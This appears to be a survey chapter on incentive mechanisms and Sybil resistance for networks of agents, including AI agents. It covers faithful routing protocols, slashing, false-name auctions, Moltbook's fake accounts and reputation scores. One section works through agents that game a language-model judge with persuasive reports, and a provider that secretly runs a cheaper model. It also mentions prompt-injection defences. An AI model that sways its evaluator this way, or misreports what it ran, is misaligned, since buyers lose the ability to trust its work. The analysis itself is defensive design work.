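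*Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (Shneidman, 2008) describes several real cases. Under TCP, the protocol that sets the pace of much internet traffic, a computer acknowledges the data it receives, and the sender uses these acknowledgments to adjust its speed. By changing 11 to 45 lines of code, researchers made a computer acknowledge data that had not yet been sent and so take far more than its share of the bandwidth. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for extraterrestrial life, ranked volunteers by how much work they submitted. Some of them hacked the software to upload junk, and their version spread to other volunteers.

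### Routing without a centre

The internet consists of many separately owned networks that carry one another's traffic. In *A BGP-based mechanism for lowest-cost routing*, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2005) asked how these networks could find the cheapest routes when only a network's owner knows its cost of carrying a packet. VCG payments would make reporting that cost honestly the best strategy, as they did for the owners of links. But there is no obvious central party to compute the payments, because some of the owners compete with one another.

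Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore had the networks compute the prices themselves, by adding a few figures to the messages they already exchange about routes. In their example, six companies, A, B, D, X, Y and Z, each own a network. Carrying a packet costs 5 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 2 for X, and only the companies between sender and destination bear a cost. For every packet that D carries, the sender owes D its cost of 1 plus the amount by which D lowers the total cost of the route.

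| Sender of a packet to Z | Cheapest route | Cheapest route without D | Owed to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Through B and D, cost 3 | Through A, cost 5 | 3 |
| B | Through D, cost 1 | Through X and A, cost 7 | 7 |
| Y | Through D, cost 1 | Through B, X and A, cost 9 | 9 |

No company needs to see the whole map, because each learns about routes from its neighbours. X learns from its neighbour A that a packet can reach Z through A at a cost of 5. B hears this from X, adds X's cost of 2 and gets 7. Y hears it from B, adds B's cost of 2 and gets 9. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the prices always settle at the VCG prices. On a map of 5,773 real networks, with every cost set to 1, the prices would settle within 11 rounds of messages, compared with 8 for finding the routes alone, and the average price would be only 1.44.

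However, Y itself computes what it owes D and keeps the tally. If Y records 2 instead of 9, it saves 7 on every packet. Feigenbaum and colleagues left open what would stop the owners from "running a different algorithm that computes prices more favorable to them".

### Faithful protocols

*Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2004) defines a protocol as faithful if no participant can gain by deviating from the protocol when revealing information about itself, passing on messages or performing computations. *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms* (Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié, 2004) informally describes a faithful protocol as one whose designer can hand out the source code, invite everyone to modify it, and prove that no modification would make them better off.

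The guarantee is an ex post Nash equilibrium, which means that following the protocol is best for each participant, even one that knows everybody's type, as long as the others follow it too. This is weaker than a dominant-strategy guarantee, which is rarely possible here because the value of computing something correctly depends on what the others do with the result.

Shneidman gives three conditions that together make a protocol faithful. First, the mechanism must be strategy-proof when a trusted centre runs it. Second, a participant must gain nothing by tampering with messages, whatever it reveals and computes. Third, it must gain nothing by computing wrongly, whatever it reveals and passes on. Because the last two conditions must hold whatever the participant does elsewhere in the protocol, they also rule out combined deviations, such as a false cost report that benefits the participant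 only if it also alters a neighbour's message.

VCG makes these conditions hard to meet, as Parkes and Shneidman (2004) explain in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*. In the earlier shared-server example, VCG charges the first agent 3 because choosing configuration A deprives the second agent of B. If the agents must search for good configurations themselves, the first agent has a reason not to find B, because it pays nothing if nobody finds B.

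One remedy is to assign each computation to agents with no stake in the result. For example, the second agent can compute what the best configuration would be if the first agent were absent, since the result affects only the first agent's payment. But such an agent also has no reason to do the computation well. The proofs assume that an indifferent agent follows the protocol, so they may not hold if the agent is offered a small bribe or wants to avoid the effort of computing.

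The designer can also restrict an agent to computations that reveal its own preferences, such as choosing among several bundles at given prices. A wrong answer then amounts to misreporting its type, which VCG already makes unprofitable.

For everything else, the designer can have several agents do the same computation, compare their results and punish any mismatch. Shneidman's version of the routing protocol does this by making every company a checker for each of its neighbours. It also adds a trusted referee, who compares results but does not compute routes or prices.

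1. **Costs.** The companies declare their costs and pass on the declarations they receive. The referee asks each company for a hash of its list, which is a short code that changes if the list does, and lets the protocol continue only if all the codes match.
2. **Routes.** Each company sends its neighbours a copy of every update it receives. The neighbours recompute its routes, and the referee compares the hashes. A mismatch restarts this stage.
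3. **Prices.** The companies compute and check prices in the same way.
4. **Traffic.** Neighbours count the packets each company sends and carries. If a company's payment records don't match its neighbours' records, the referee imposes a fine slightly larger than the discrepancy.

Suppose Y, whose neighbours are B and D, again tries to lower its price from 9 to 2. Y could send D an altered copy of B's update, but B still has the original and would calculate 9, so the hashes would differ. Even if Y and its neighbours somehow settled on the same wrong price, the error would show up in Z's figures, because what Y owes D for a packet to Z must equal what Z owes D for a packet to Y.

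In stages 2 and 3, a restart is enough punishment because every company wants its traffic to flow, and none flows until the figures match. In simulations on real maps of the internet, the checking increased a network's message traffic by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on how many neighbours it had. Capping the number of neighbours reduced this to a factor of 2 to 10. The proof also assumes that costs and routes stay fixed and that nobody colludes, and Shneidman concedes that the protocol could not run on a live network in this form. *BB-M-DPOP* extends the approach beyond routing with a protocol in which agents jointly solve an optimisation problem and faithfully implement VCG.

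### Participants that ignore incentives

Under the restart rule, a single broken computer that keeps sending the wrong hash can prevent the network from ever carrying traffic, and no incentive will make it stop.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) proposed a model with three kinds of participant. Rational participants depart from the protocol only if they benefit from doing so. Altruistic participants follow it even when this leaves them worse off. Byzantine participants may do anything, because they are broken, misconfigured or hacked, or because they want something the designer did not anticipate, such as to harm the others.

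Engineers already knew how to build systems that tolerate Byzantine participants, but only up to a limited number. If selfish behaviour counts as a fault, every participant may be faulty, which exceeds that limit. Designs for selfish participants can handle everyone being selfish, but one broken participant can be enough to disrupt them.

Altruists can weaken incentives too. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, rewards users who upload by letting them download faster. But many users leave the program running after their own download has finished, and it then uploads to others whether or not they upload anything themselves. This lets selfish users download without uploading.

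Aiyer and colleagues assume that at most (*n* − 2)/3 of *n* participants are Byzantine, which is 16 in a group of 50, and that all the others are rational, so they don't rely on altruists. They count colluding participants as Byzantine. They also assume that rational participants are cautious, meaning that each expects the maximum number of Byzantine participants and expects them to act in whatever way hurts it most.

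The test case was a backup service in which members store one another's files. If a member signs a promise to store a particular file and later returns the wrong data under its signature, the two signed messages together prove its misconduct. Silence is harder to punish, because an outsider can't tell whether the accused failed to send a message or the accuser is lying.

The protocol has several ways to deal with members who withhold messages. Members refuse service to anyone who fails to send them an expected message, and they can impose extra work on anyone who replies late. When a member can choose between sending a useful message and sending an excuse, the protocol makes both take the same effort. For important requests, the group acts as a joint witness, so it can also prove a failure to reply. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes in under four minutes and could recover the data after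 three computers had failed. The protocol requires identities that are expensive to obtain, since one person with enough accounts could exceed the number of Byzantine members it can tolerate.

### Payment after the work is done

Even if the agents compute the outcome correctly, they may not carry it out. Zhang and de Weerdt, in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, give an example with two agents. Agent 1 wants a two-step task done, which is worth 10 to it. It can do the first step itself at a cost of 8, but only agent 2 can do the second, at a cost of 1. VCG pays agent 2 the task's value minus agent 1's cost, which is 2. If agent 2 is paid in advance, it gains 1 by doing the work and 2 by not doing it. If it doesn't do the work, agent 1 loses the 8 it has already spent.

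Payment should therefore depend on what the agents actually did. Nisan and Ronen had already used this idea in their 2001 paper, in "mechanisms with verification". The idea also solves the earlier problem of getting five machines to finish five jobs as early as possible, where one machine needs 59 minutes per job and the others need 60.

Now suppose the designer can measure how long each machine works. The mechanism picks the schedule that would finish earliest according to the reports. It then pays each owner for its machine's actual working time, which covers the owner's cost, plus a bonus. The bonus is the time the other machines would have needed without this one, minus the finishing time, which the designer calculates from this machine's measured times and the others' reported ones. If the others are honest, the fast machine's owner faces these results:

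| What the owner does | Jobs | Finishing time (minutes) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 59 minutes per job and works at full speed | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Reports 200 to avoid work | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Reports 10 to get more work | 5 | 295 | −175 |
| Reports 59 but takes 90 | 1 | 90 | 30 |

The owner earns most when the jobs finish as early as possible, so it has no reason to lie or work slowly. This holds whatever the other owners report. However, the designer must find the best schedule, which is hard with many jobs, and measure working time reliably.

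Tasks that depend on one another are harder. Zhang and de Weerdt proved that if agents may deliberately fail to do their part, no mechanism that always picks the best plan can make honesty a dominant strategy, even if monitoring catches every failure. They settle for an ex post Nash equilibrium. An agent that fails pays more than it could have gained, and the mechanism compensates the others for their costs, so agent 1 gets its 8 back. But agent 2 may not have 8 to pay, and then someone else has to cover the loss. The monitor also can't distinguish a deliberate failure from an accident.

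### Deposits that misconduct forfeits

A deposit ensures that a penalty can be collected. The largest working example may be Ethereum, a blockchain in which thousands of computers called validators propose and vote on new blocks of transactions. To run a validator, an owner must deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. Since an upgrade in May 2025, up to 2,048 ether can count towards one validator's stake.

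Ethereum's consensus specification reserves its heaviest penalty, called slashing, for a few offences. A validator is slashed for proposing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two different blocks in the same round, or casting a vote that contradicts an earlier one in a particular way. Each offence leaves two signed messages that cannot both be legitimate. Anyone can verify this proof, and the validator that publishes it in a block earns a small reward.

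Under the rules introduced in May 2025, a slashed validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its stake, or about 0.008 ether out of 32. The network expels it and holds the rest of its deposit for about 36 days. Halfway through that period comes a second penalty, which depends on how much other stake was slashed at around the same time:

share of the deposit lost = 3 × share of all stake slashed, up to the whole deposit.

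If validators with 1% of all stake are slashed together, each loses 3% of its stake, or 0.96 ether out of 32. If they hold a third, each loses everything. The penalty rises this steeply because two conflicting histories can be finalised only if validators with at least a third of the stake break the rules together. An owner who accidentally runs the same validator on two computers will usually lose very little.

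Being offline does not prove that a validator is dishonest. An offline validator normally loses about as much as it would have earned by voting, but the losses grow if so many validators are offline that the network can't finalise new blocks. Other harmful conduct, such as leaving out a rival's transactions, may not produce any contradictory signatures. A deposit also cannot deter an attacker who stands to gain more elsewhere than the deposit is worth.

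Deposits are also harder to use for work whose quality a program can't check. Suppose a company is paid to run a large language model but secretly uses a cheaper one. A cryptographic proof could show that it ran the right model, but in *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for each non-linear activation, a basic operation inside such models. Running the job again on a second computer would only double the computation. However, two correct runs of the same model can produce different text, so comparing hashes of the outputs would punish honest companies. A judge, increasingly another language model, has to decide whether the answers are equally good.

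### When a language model is the judge

An agent can profit by persuading the judge instead of doing the work well. Suppose a contract pays 100 if a language model judges that a job succeeded. Careful work costs the agent 40 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs 5 and succeeds 30% of the time. With an accurate judge, careful work earns 50 on average and careless work earns 25. But if the agent can write reports that get half of its failed jobs accepted, careless work earns 60 and careful work only 55.

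Della Penna's remedy keeps each report away from the verdict that determines its author's pay. He compares it to defences against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a document take control of a model. One such defence has a quarantined model read the untrusted text and stops that text from changing what the rest of the system does. A buyer of advice can't go that far, because good advice is supposed to change the decision. Della Penna therefore has the system first reduce each report to a record of its claims, forecasts and evidence. People can still read the persuasive passages, but good writing alone doesn't make them official evidence.

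Paying all advisers according to one shared verdict also weakens each adviser's incentive to report honestly. Suppose each of several advisers is right 80% of the time, the judge follows the majority, and everyone gets a bonus if the verdict is correct. With three advisers, one adviser's report decides the verdict 32% of the time. With 11 advisers this falls to 2.6%, and with 21 to 0.2%, so an adviser has almost nothing to gain from an honest report. Della Penna proved that in a standard model of overlapping information, the incentive to be honest shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows if payment depends on the shared decision. This incentive does not disappear if each adviser's report is scored against a verdict that leaves that report out.

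The buyer also needs to know how far a report can sway the judge. Della Penna shows that testing the judge from outside cannot certify that this influence is small when there are many possible verdicts. He proposes limiting the influence by design with differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to a result to hide the effect of any one input. For example, if changing one report can never raise or lower the probability of any verdict by more than a factor of 1.1, the report can shift those probabilities by less than 5 percentage points in total. But such a judge must also largely ignore a report that contains true and relevant evidence, so the buyer needs other evidence of whether the work succeeded.

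## One agent posing as many

The mechanisms described so far treat each name as one participant. VCG ensures that a bidder gains nothing by misreporting its values, but the proof covers only a bidder that submits a single report. On an open network, a bidder may need only a second email address to submit a second report.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed how a bidder can profit from posing as several bidders. Suppose two items are for sale, and one bidder values each at 7 and the pair at 14. A rival wants only the pair and offers 12. The first bidder wins both items, and VCG charges it 12, the loss it causes the rival.

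Suppose the first bidder enters under two names, each offering 7 for a different item. Their combined 14 still beats the rival's 12. Without the first name, the best total for the others would be the rival's 12. With it, the others get 7, the value of the second name's item. The first name therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5. The second name also pays 5, so the bidder gets both items for 10.

| How the bidder enters | Bids | Total payment |
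|---|---|---|
| One name | 7 for each item, 14 for the pair | 12 |
| Two names, true values | 7 for one item under each name | 10 |
| Two names, inflated values | 12 for one item under each name | 0 |

VCG charges each name for the loss it causes all other participants, who now include the bidder's other name. If the bidder bids 12 under each name, neither name appears to cause any loss, and the bidder pays nothing. Even a bidder that valued the items at only 1 each could win them this way against a rival who values the pair at 12. Inflating the bids is risky, though, because if the rival offered 20, the two names would still win, but the bidder would pay 16 for items worth at most 14 to it. Splitting the bid honestly carries no such risk against this kind of rival.

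### Auctions that extra names cannot beat

A mechanism is false-name-proof if reporting honestly under one name is a dominant strategy, however many names a participant could use. Yokoo and colleagues assumed that nobody can bid under another real bidder's name, and that only a name's owner knows whose it is. They proved that no false-name-proof auction for several items can always give the items to the bidders who value them most, and the numbers from the example are enough to show why.

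1. Suppose three separate bidders take part. One offers 7 for the first item, another offers 7 for the second, and the rival offers 12 for the pair. An efficient auction sells to the first two. Either of them would still win with any bid above 5, so the auction can't charge either more than 5 without giving it a reason to bid less.
2. Now suppose a single bidder values each item at 7 and faces the same rival. An efficient auction gives it both items. The auction can't charge it more than 10, because the bidder could otherwise enter under two names and recreate the first case.
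3. Finally, suppose the bidder values each item at 5.5, or 11 for the pair. An efficient auction now sells to the rival. But if the bidder claims to value each item at 7, it gets both for at most 10, as in the second case, and gains at least 1 by lying.

VCG is safe in some markets. Let *U*(*Y*) be the highest total value that a set of bidders *Y* can get from the items. Yokoo and colleagues proved that VCG is false-name-proof if, for every set *Y*, every larger set *Z* that contains it, and every group *W*,

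*U*(*Z* ∪ *W*) − *U*(*Z*) ≤ *U*(*Y* ∪ *W*) − *U*(*Y*).

Under this condition, a newcomer never adds more value to a large group than to a smaller group within it. The example breaks this condition because a bidder who offers 7 for the second item adds nothing if only the rival is present, but adds 2 if someone else already offers 7 for the first item.

The condition holds if raising the price of some items never reduces any bidder's demand for the others. For example, it holds when the units for sale are identical and no bidder values an additional unit more than the one before. It can fail when items are worth more together, which is common in computing, where a job may need both a processor and memory. The auction must also reject bids that don't fit the condition, because one such bid can make false names profitable for another bidder.

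The simplest false-name-proof auction sells all the items as one bundle at the second-highest bid. Only one name can win, and a bidder's extra names can only raise the price it pays. But if two bidders each value a different item at 7 and a rival values the pair at 12, the rival wins the bundle, and the total value is 12 instead of 14. If ten bidders each value a different item at 7, the total is 7 instead of 70. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) lists more refined designs, including one with the smallest worst-case loss possible for a false-name-proof auction.

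*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) examines the use of multiple names in BRACE, a mechanism that allocates bundles of goods at computed prices. As the market grows, the gain from misreporting under a single name shrinks towards zero, because one report hardly moves the prices, but the gain for an agent with many names does so only if its share of all names also shrinks towards zero. An agent that keeps a tenth of the names can still profit by coordinating their reports, however large the market becomes.

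### When nobody can vouch for a name

Systems without a centre are even more exposed. Shneidman's routing protocol, for example, relies on several neighbours to check each company's calculations, so a computer posing as three of those neighbours would be checking itself.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, gave this use of many identities its name. He proved in 2002 that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A computer can otherwise judge a stranger only by testing it or by trusting others' word. The only useful test is a task that one computer couldn't do for two names at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur found four problems with these methods:

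- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the tests under 1,000 names.
- If the tests take place at different times, one computer can pass them one after another under any number of names.
- If a certain number of accepted names can vouch for a new one, an attacker that obtains that many can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak computer can acquire several names. Suppose there are 100 honest participants and a newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for it. The attacker can show a different name to each group of ten and end up with ten accepted names.

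The first problem alone rules out most open systems, since a network that admits phones may also face attackers with data centres. Douceur adds that some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a system that identifies computers by their network addresses depends on whoever assigns those addresses, and it can lose its protection if they change how they assign them.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

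An owner can also use names one after another, dropping each when it acquires a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game between strangers who meet at random each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see what each name did in the past.

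If names are permanent, players can maintain full cooperation by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round. This works as long as no more than half of the players leave after each round. But if players can freely change names, a player can cheat for 2 points, return under a new name and cheat again.

Players can prevent this by treating newcomers worse than established players. In its first round, a newcomer cooperates while an established player defects against it, so the newcomer gets −1. An established player that cheats another gains 1 extra point in that round, but must start again as a newcomer and gets −1 in the next round instead of 1. On average, cheating gains the player nothing if it has at least an even chance of still playing in the next round.

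Honest newcomers are distrusted too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Players could instead distrust newcomers only after an established player has misbehaved, but a single malicious player or typing error would then trigger the distrust. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer.

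Reputation scores based on participants' ratings of one another have a similar weakness. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no symmetric reputation rule is Sybil-proof. A symmetric rule computes scores from the pattern of ratings alone, regardless of who the participants are. An attacker can therefore create a fake copy of every participant and have the copies rate one another exactly as the real participants do. The copy of the most trusted participant then gets the same score as the original.

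Some asymmetric rules resist Sybils. For example, a rule can start from participants that someone has chosen to trust and count only the trust that flows outward from them. Fakes that praise one another then gain nothing unless trust reaches them from outside their group. Such a rule is only as good as the choice of starting points, and an honest newcomer whom nobody in the trusted group knows is no better off than a fake.

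### More than a million agents, about 17,000 owners

Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing. An owner can use a short script to start a thousand language-model agents, give each its own name and writing style, and have them praise one another, vote or bid.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

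Neither figure is a reliable count of independent participants. According to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database*, one security researcher had created more than 400,000 accounts while testing the site's limits. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 agents that posted or commented during its observation period. The number of owners may also be too high. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 31% of 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X had no followers, which suggests that people created them just for Moltbook. It also found that 31% of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups with nearly identical names, the largest of which had 167 agents.

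An operator can't correct for this with statistics about the accounts. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) proved that no inequality measure can both be unaffected by fake identities and always fall when a richer participant gives some of its wealth to a poorer one. The operator also can't predict whether split accounts will raise or lower the usual measures. For example, if two owners hold 10 each and one splits its holding into accounts of 9 and 1, an equal system looks unequal.

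### Charging for each name

If names are too easy to get, the operator can charge for them. In the auction example, a second name saves the bidder 2 if it splits its bid honestly and 12 if it inflates both bids, so the fee has to be at least 12 to deter both. But the operator can't tell a second name from a first, so honest bidders have to pay the fee too. A bidder that expects to gain only 3 from the auction will stay away. Friedman and Resnick make the same objection to entry fees, which let players trust newcomers but exclude those with little to gain.

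The attacker may also pay less per name than the operator intends. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, studied requirements that an attacker can meet once and reuse, such as a phone number that can verify several accounts. Suppose a number costs *K* and can support *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c* to set up. An honest user with one account pays *K* + *c*, while an attacker that uses each number fully pays only

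*K*/*m* + *c*

per account.

Maleki and colleagues applied this to published prices for phone-verified Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents, while a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could support at least five accounts. Sixty accounts would have cost $8.74 with a separate code for each, but between $2.02 and $5.38 with shared SIM cards. An operator that assumed one payment per account would therefore have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. These prices illustrate the method but are too old to show what an attack costs today.

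Raising the price of a code can make matters worse. If SIM cards cost 42 cents and the price of a code rises by a cent, honest users pay the extra cent but the attacker doesn't, because it doesn't buy codes. A limit of three accounts per number would work better. It would bring the attacker's cost back to $8.74 without raising the cost for a user with one account, though it would inconvenience families or offices that share a number. If SIM cards cost only 14 cents, the limit would have to be one account per number.

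Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, relies on volunteers' computers to relay traffic. In 2023 it raised the limit on how many relays can share a network address. Maleki and colleagues estimate that raising the limit from two to eight made it 8% to 72% cheaper to gain control of a quarter of an important directory, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

A system can also base influence on a resource that an owner can't increase by splitting it among several identities. Ethereum, for instance, weights validators' votes by their deposits, so an owner gains no influence by dividing a deposit between two validators. But the richest owners then have the most influence, and they can also save money by running many validators on shared equipment.

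### Proving who is behind an agent

Proof of personhood aims to give each human being exactly one identity. An early scheme by Ford and Strauss, called pseudonym parties, has people meet in person and gives each of them one online persona. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which provides the simultaneous test that Douceur's proof requires.

Friedman and Resnick had proposed a similar rule in which a central issuer would give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. Encryption would keep the pseudonym separate from the person's real name, so a community could keep a banned user from returning without needing to know who the user was.

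Checking identities takes the most work. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that someone usually has to do it by hand or in person, which is slow in a large system, and that the issuer must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities. People can also sell or lend their identities, and an attacker may be able to hire a few hundred of them cheaply. One person can also legitimately run many agents, so proof that a person runs one agent doesn't show how many others that person runs.

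Many proposals therefore tie each agent to a verified owner. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes a Meta executive describing a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". In the auction example, a seller with a reliable registry could see that two names share an owner, merge their bids and charge 12.

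A registry of agents depends on how well it verifies their owners. Moltbook already linked agents to owner accounts on X, but those accounts were easy to create. A company can also register its agents through several subsidiaries. Stolen credentials are another weakness. Wiz found that anyone could read the access keys of every agent on Moltbook and post in that agent's name, so even a correct link to an owner did not show who was acting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists common standards for identifying agents among the remaining gaps.

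### Many agents, one piece of evidence

Even a perfect registry can't ensure that agents know different things. A thousand agents with a thousand different owners may all have read the same web page. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses the term "epistemic Sybil" for a report that adds no information to the reports already received, whoever sent it. In symbols,

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

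where Θ is the unknown fact, *R* is the earlier reports, *Z* is the new one, and *I* measures what *Z* adds to what *R* already reveals about Θ.

Suppose two agents, each right 70% of the time, both answer yes to a question on which yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the second agent copied the first, the chance that they are right is still 70%. If they used separate evidence, it rises to

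0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

The two answers look the same in both cases, so no rule that sees only the answers can give the right probability every time.

Bara tested what happens when a system treats one model's repeated estimates as independent. A small language model repeatedly read short documents about invented companies and estimated their revenue. The system combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one reading of one document, it did so 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same document, the range became far too narrow and contained the true figure only 26% of the time. A method that accounted for the shared document stayed between 85% and 94%. When 16 readings came from 16 different documents, both methods reached about 93%.

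Looking for similar wording is a poor way to find the copies. When Bara tried a filter that grouped similar reports, its results changed a lot with how the reports were written but hardly at all with a fourfold change in the number of sources. Records of where each report came from work better, but agents that profit from seeming independent may falsify them. Peer scoring, which pays an agent according to how its report compares with others, can reward copying if it doesn't check why reports agree.

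Accurate records wouldn't reveal every shared source of error. When the same model read the same document several times, the correlation between its errors was about 0.72. Adding more copies of that model therefore removes only a small part of the error, even if each copy has a different owner.

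## Repeated dealings and reputation

An owner that cannot easily change its agent's name bears the consequences of what the agent did under that name. If the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, the prospect of future dealings can make cheating unprofitable even when nobody collects fines or enforces contracts.

Suppose two agents regularly do jobs for each other, and each can work properly or cheat by returning junk. Each gets 3 in a round if both work properly and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, cheating is the dominant strategy, as in any prisoner's dilemma.

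Now suppose there is no fixed last round. Each agent works properly until the other cheats, and from then on it always cheats. Let δ be what a point in the next round is worth relative to a point in this one. An agent that cheats gains 2 now, but in every later round it gets 1 instead of 3. Those losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ), so cheating doesn't pay if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ ½.

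The threat works if δ, the value of the next round relative to this one, is at least 0.5. δ includes the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that discounts the future by only 10% but has a 50% chance of never meeting its partner again has a δ of 0.45, so it will cheat because its δ is below the threshold.

The threat of retaliation disappears if both agents know which round is last. Both cheat in that round because nothing follows it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that cooperation can survive in a long but finite game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will retaliate even at a loss to itself.

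### What else the threat can sustain

The folk theorem, which game theorists knew long before anyone published it, generalises the example. A player's minimum payoff is the lowest average payoff the others can hold it to. If the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its minimum payoff can be a Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. As in the example, the proof relies on the threat that a player who deviates will get only its minimum payoff forever after.

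The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the example, an agent can always secure 1 by cheating. Suppose agent 1 cheats in every second round and agent 2 always works properly, so that they average 4 and 1.5. If agent 2 ever cheats, agent 1 cheats forever after and agent 2 gets only 1 per round. Agent 2 therefore keeps working properly once δ exceeds about 0.84. Both agents cheating in every round is also an equilibrium, and sellers can use the same kind of threat to keep prices high. A designer who relies on repetition still has to get the agents to the right equilibrium.

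Agents also need a reason to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma they have one, since an agent facing a cheat gets 1 if it also cheats and 0 if it works. Harsher punishments may hurt the agents that impose them, so Fudenberg and Maskin build strategies in which players punish anyone who fails to punish, or reward those who do.

### BitTorrent and a client that exploits it

The file-sharing system BitTorrent tested reciprocity on a very large scale. In its reference software, each user's program, or client, divides its upload capacity equally among the users who have recently sent it data fastest, and it reviews this choice every ten seconds. It also sends data to two users picked at random and changes them every 30 seconds, which gives newcomers a chance to receive data and may uncover better partners. BitTorrent's designer, Bram Cohen, called the method tit-for-tat, after the strategy of copying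 the other player's last move.

In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues looked for contributions that a user could withhold without losing anything. They measured upload speeds across about 300,000 network addresses in April 2006 and fed them into a model of the reference client. In the model, a user who sent each partner about 14 kilobytes per second was almost certain to get data back. Cutting the rate from 100 kilobytes per second to 15 lowered the chance of getting data back by only 1%, but cutting it further to 10 lowered the chance by roughly 40%.

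Their modified client, BitTyrant, exploits this gap. For each partner *p* it estimates *d*ₚ, the speed at which *p* sends data, and *u*ₚ, the lowest upload speed that will keep *p* sending. It serves partners in decreasing order of *d*ₚ/*u*ₚ until its capacity runs out. BitTyrant offers a partner 10% less upload speed after it has sent data for three rounds in a row, and 20% more if it stops sending.

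Suppose every partner returns 20 to anyone who sends it at least 15. A client that splits 60 equally among three partners receives 60. With the same 60, BitTyrant would send 15 to each of four partners and receive 80.

Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and an ordinary client side by side in 114 real groups of users sharing a file. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter of downloads were at least twice as fast.

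The effect on everyone else depended on what BitTyrant's users did with the capacity they saved. In a test network of 350 computers, downloads became faster overall when everyone used BitTyrant but still gave away their spare capacity. When fast users instead limited their uploads to what helped their own downloads, a slow user's average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Even a user with an upload capacity of 100 kilobytes per second waited 190 seconds instead of 108. Each user still did better with BitTyrant than with the ordinary client, whatever the others used.

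Piatek and colleagues conclude that BitTorrent worked well mainly because most people ran the software without modifying it. Designers have little reason to rely on that in a network of agents that can rewrite their own clients.

### Building a score from ratings

A BitTorrent client acts on its own experience of each partner. But in a large market, two traders may never meet again, so a cheat can move on to the next victim. Reputation systems address this by sharing each trader's experience with the others.

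On the auction site eBay, buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale. A seller's score was the number of different users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively, so a seller with more customers could score higher even if a larger share of them were unhappy. A seller with 1,000 satisfied customers and 300 angry ones would score 700, while a seller with 400 satisfied customers and no angry ones would score 400.

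Another method, which Prost lists as the beta reputation system, estimates the chance that the next deal will go well. With *g* good ratings and *b* bad ones, the usual estimate is

(*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2).

Three good ratings out of three give a score of 0.80, and 98 out of 100 give 0.97, so a short perfect record counts for less than a long, nearly perfect one. Ratings can also count for less as they age, so that a trader cannot rely on good ratings from long ago.

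Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured the value of a good reputation score to a seller. An established dealer in vintage postcards, with a score above 2,000, sold matched lots under his own name and under seven new names. In 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established name, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%. Jiao and Przepiorka (2021) combined 107 studies of online markets and found that sellers with better reputations tend to have better sales.

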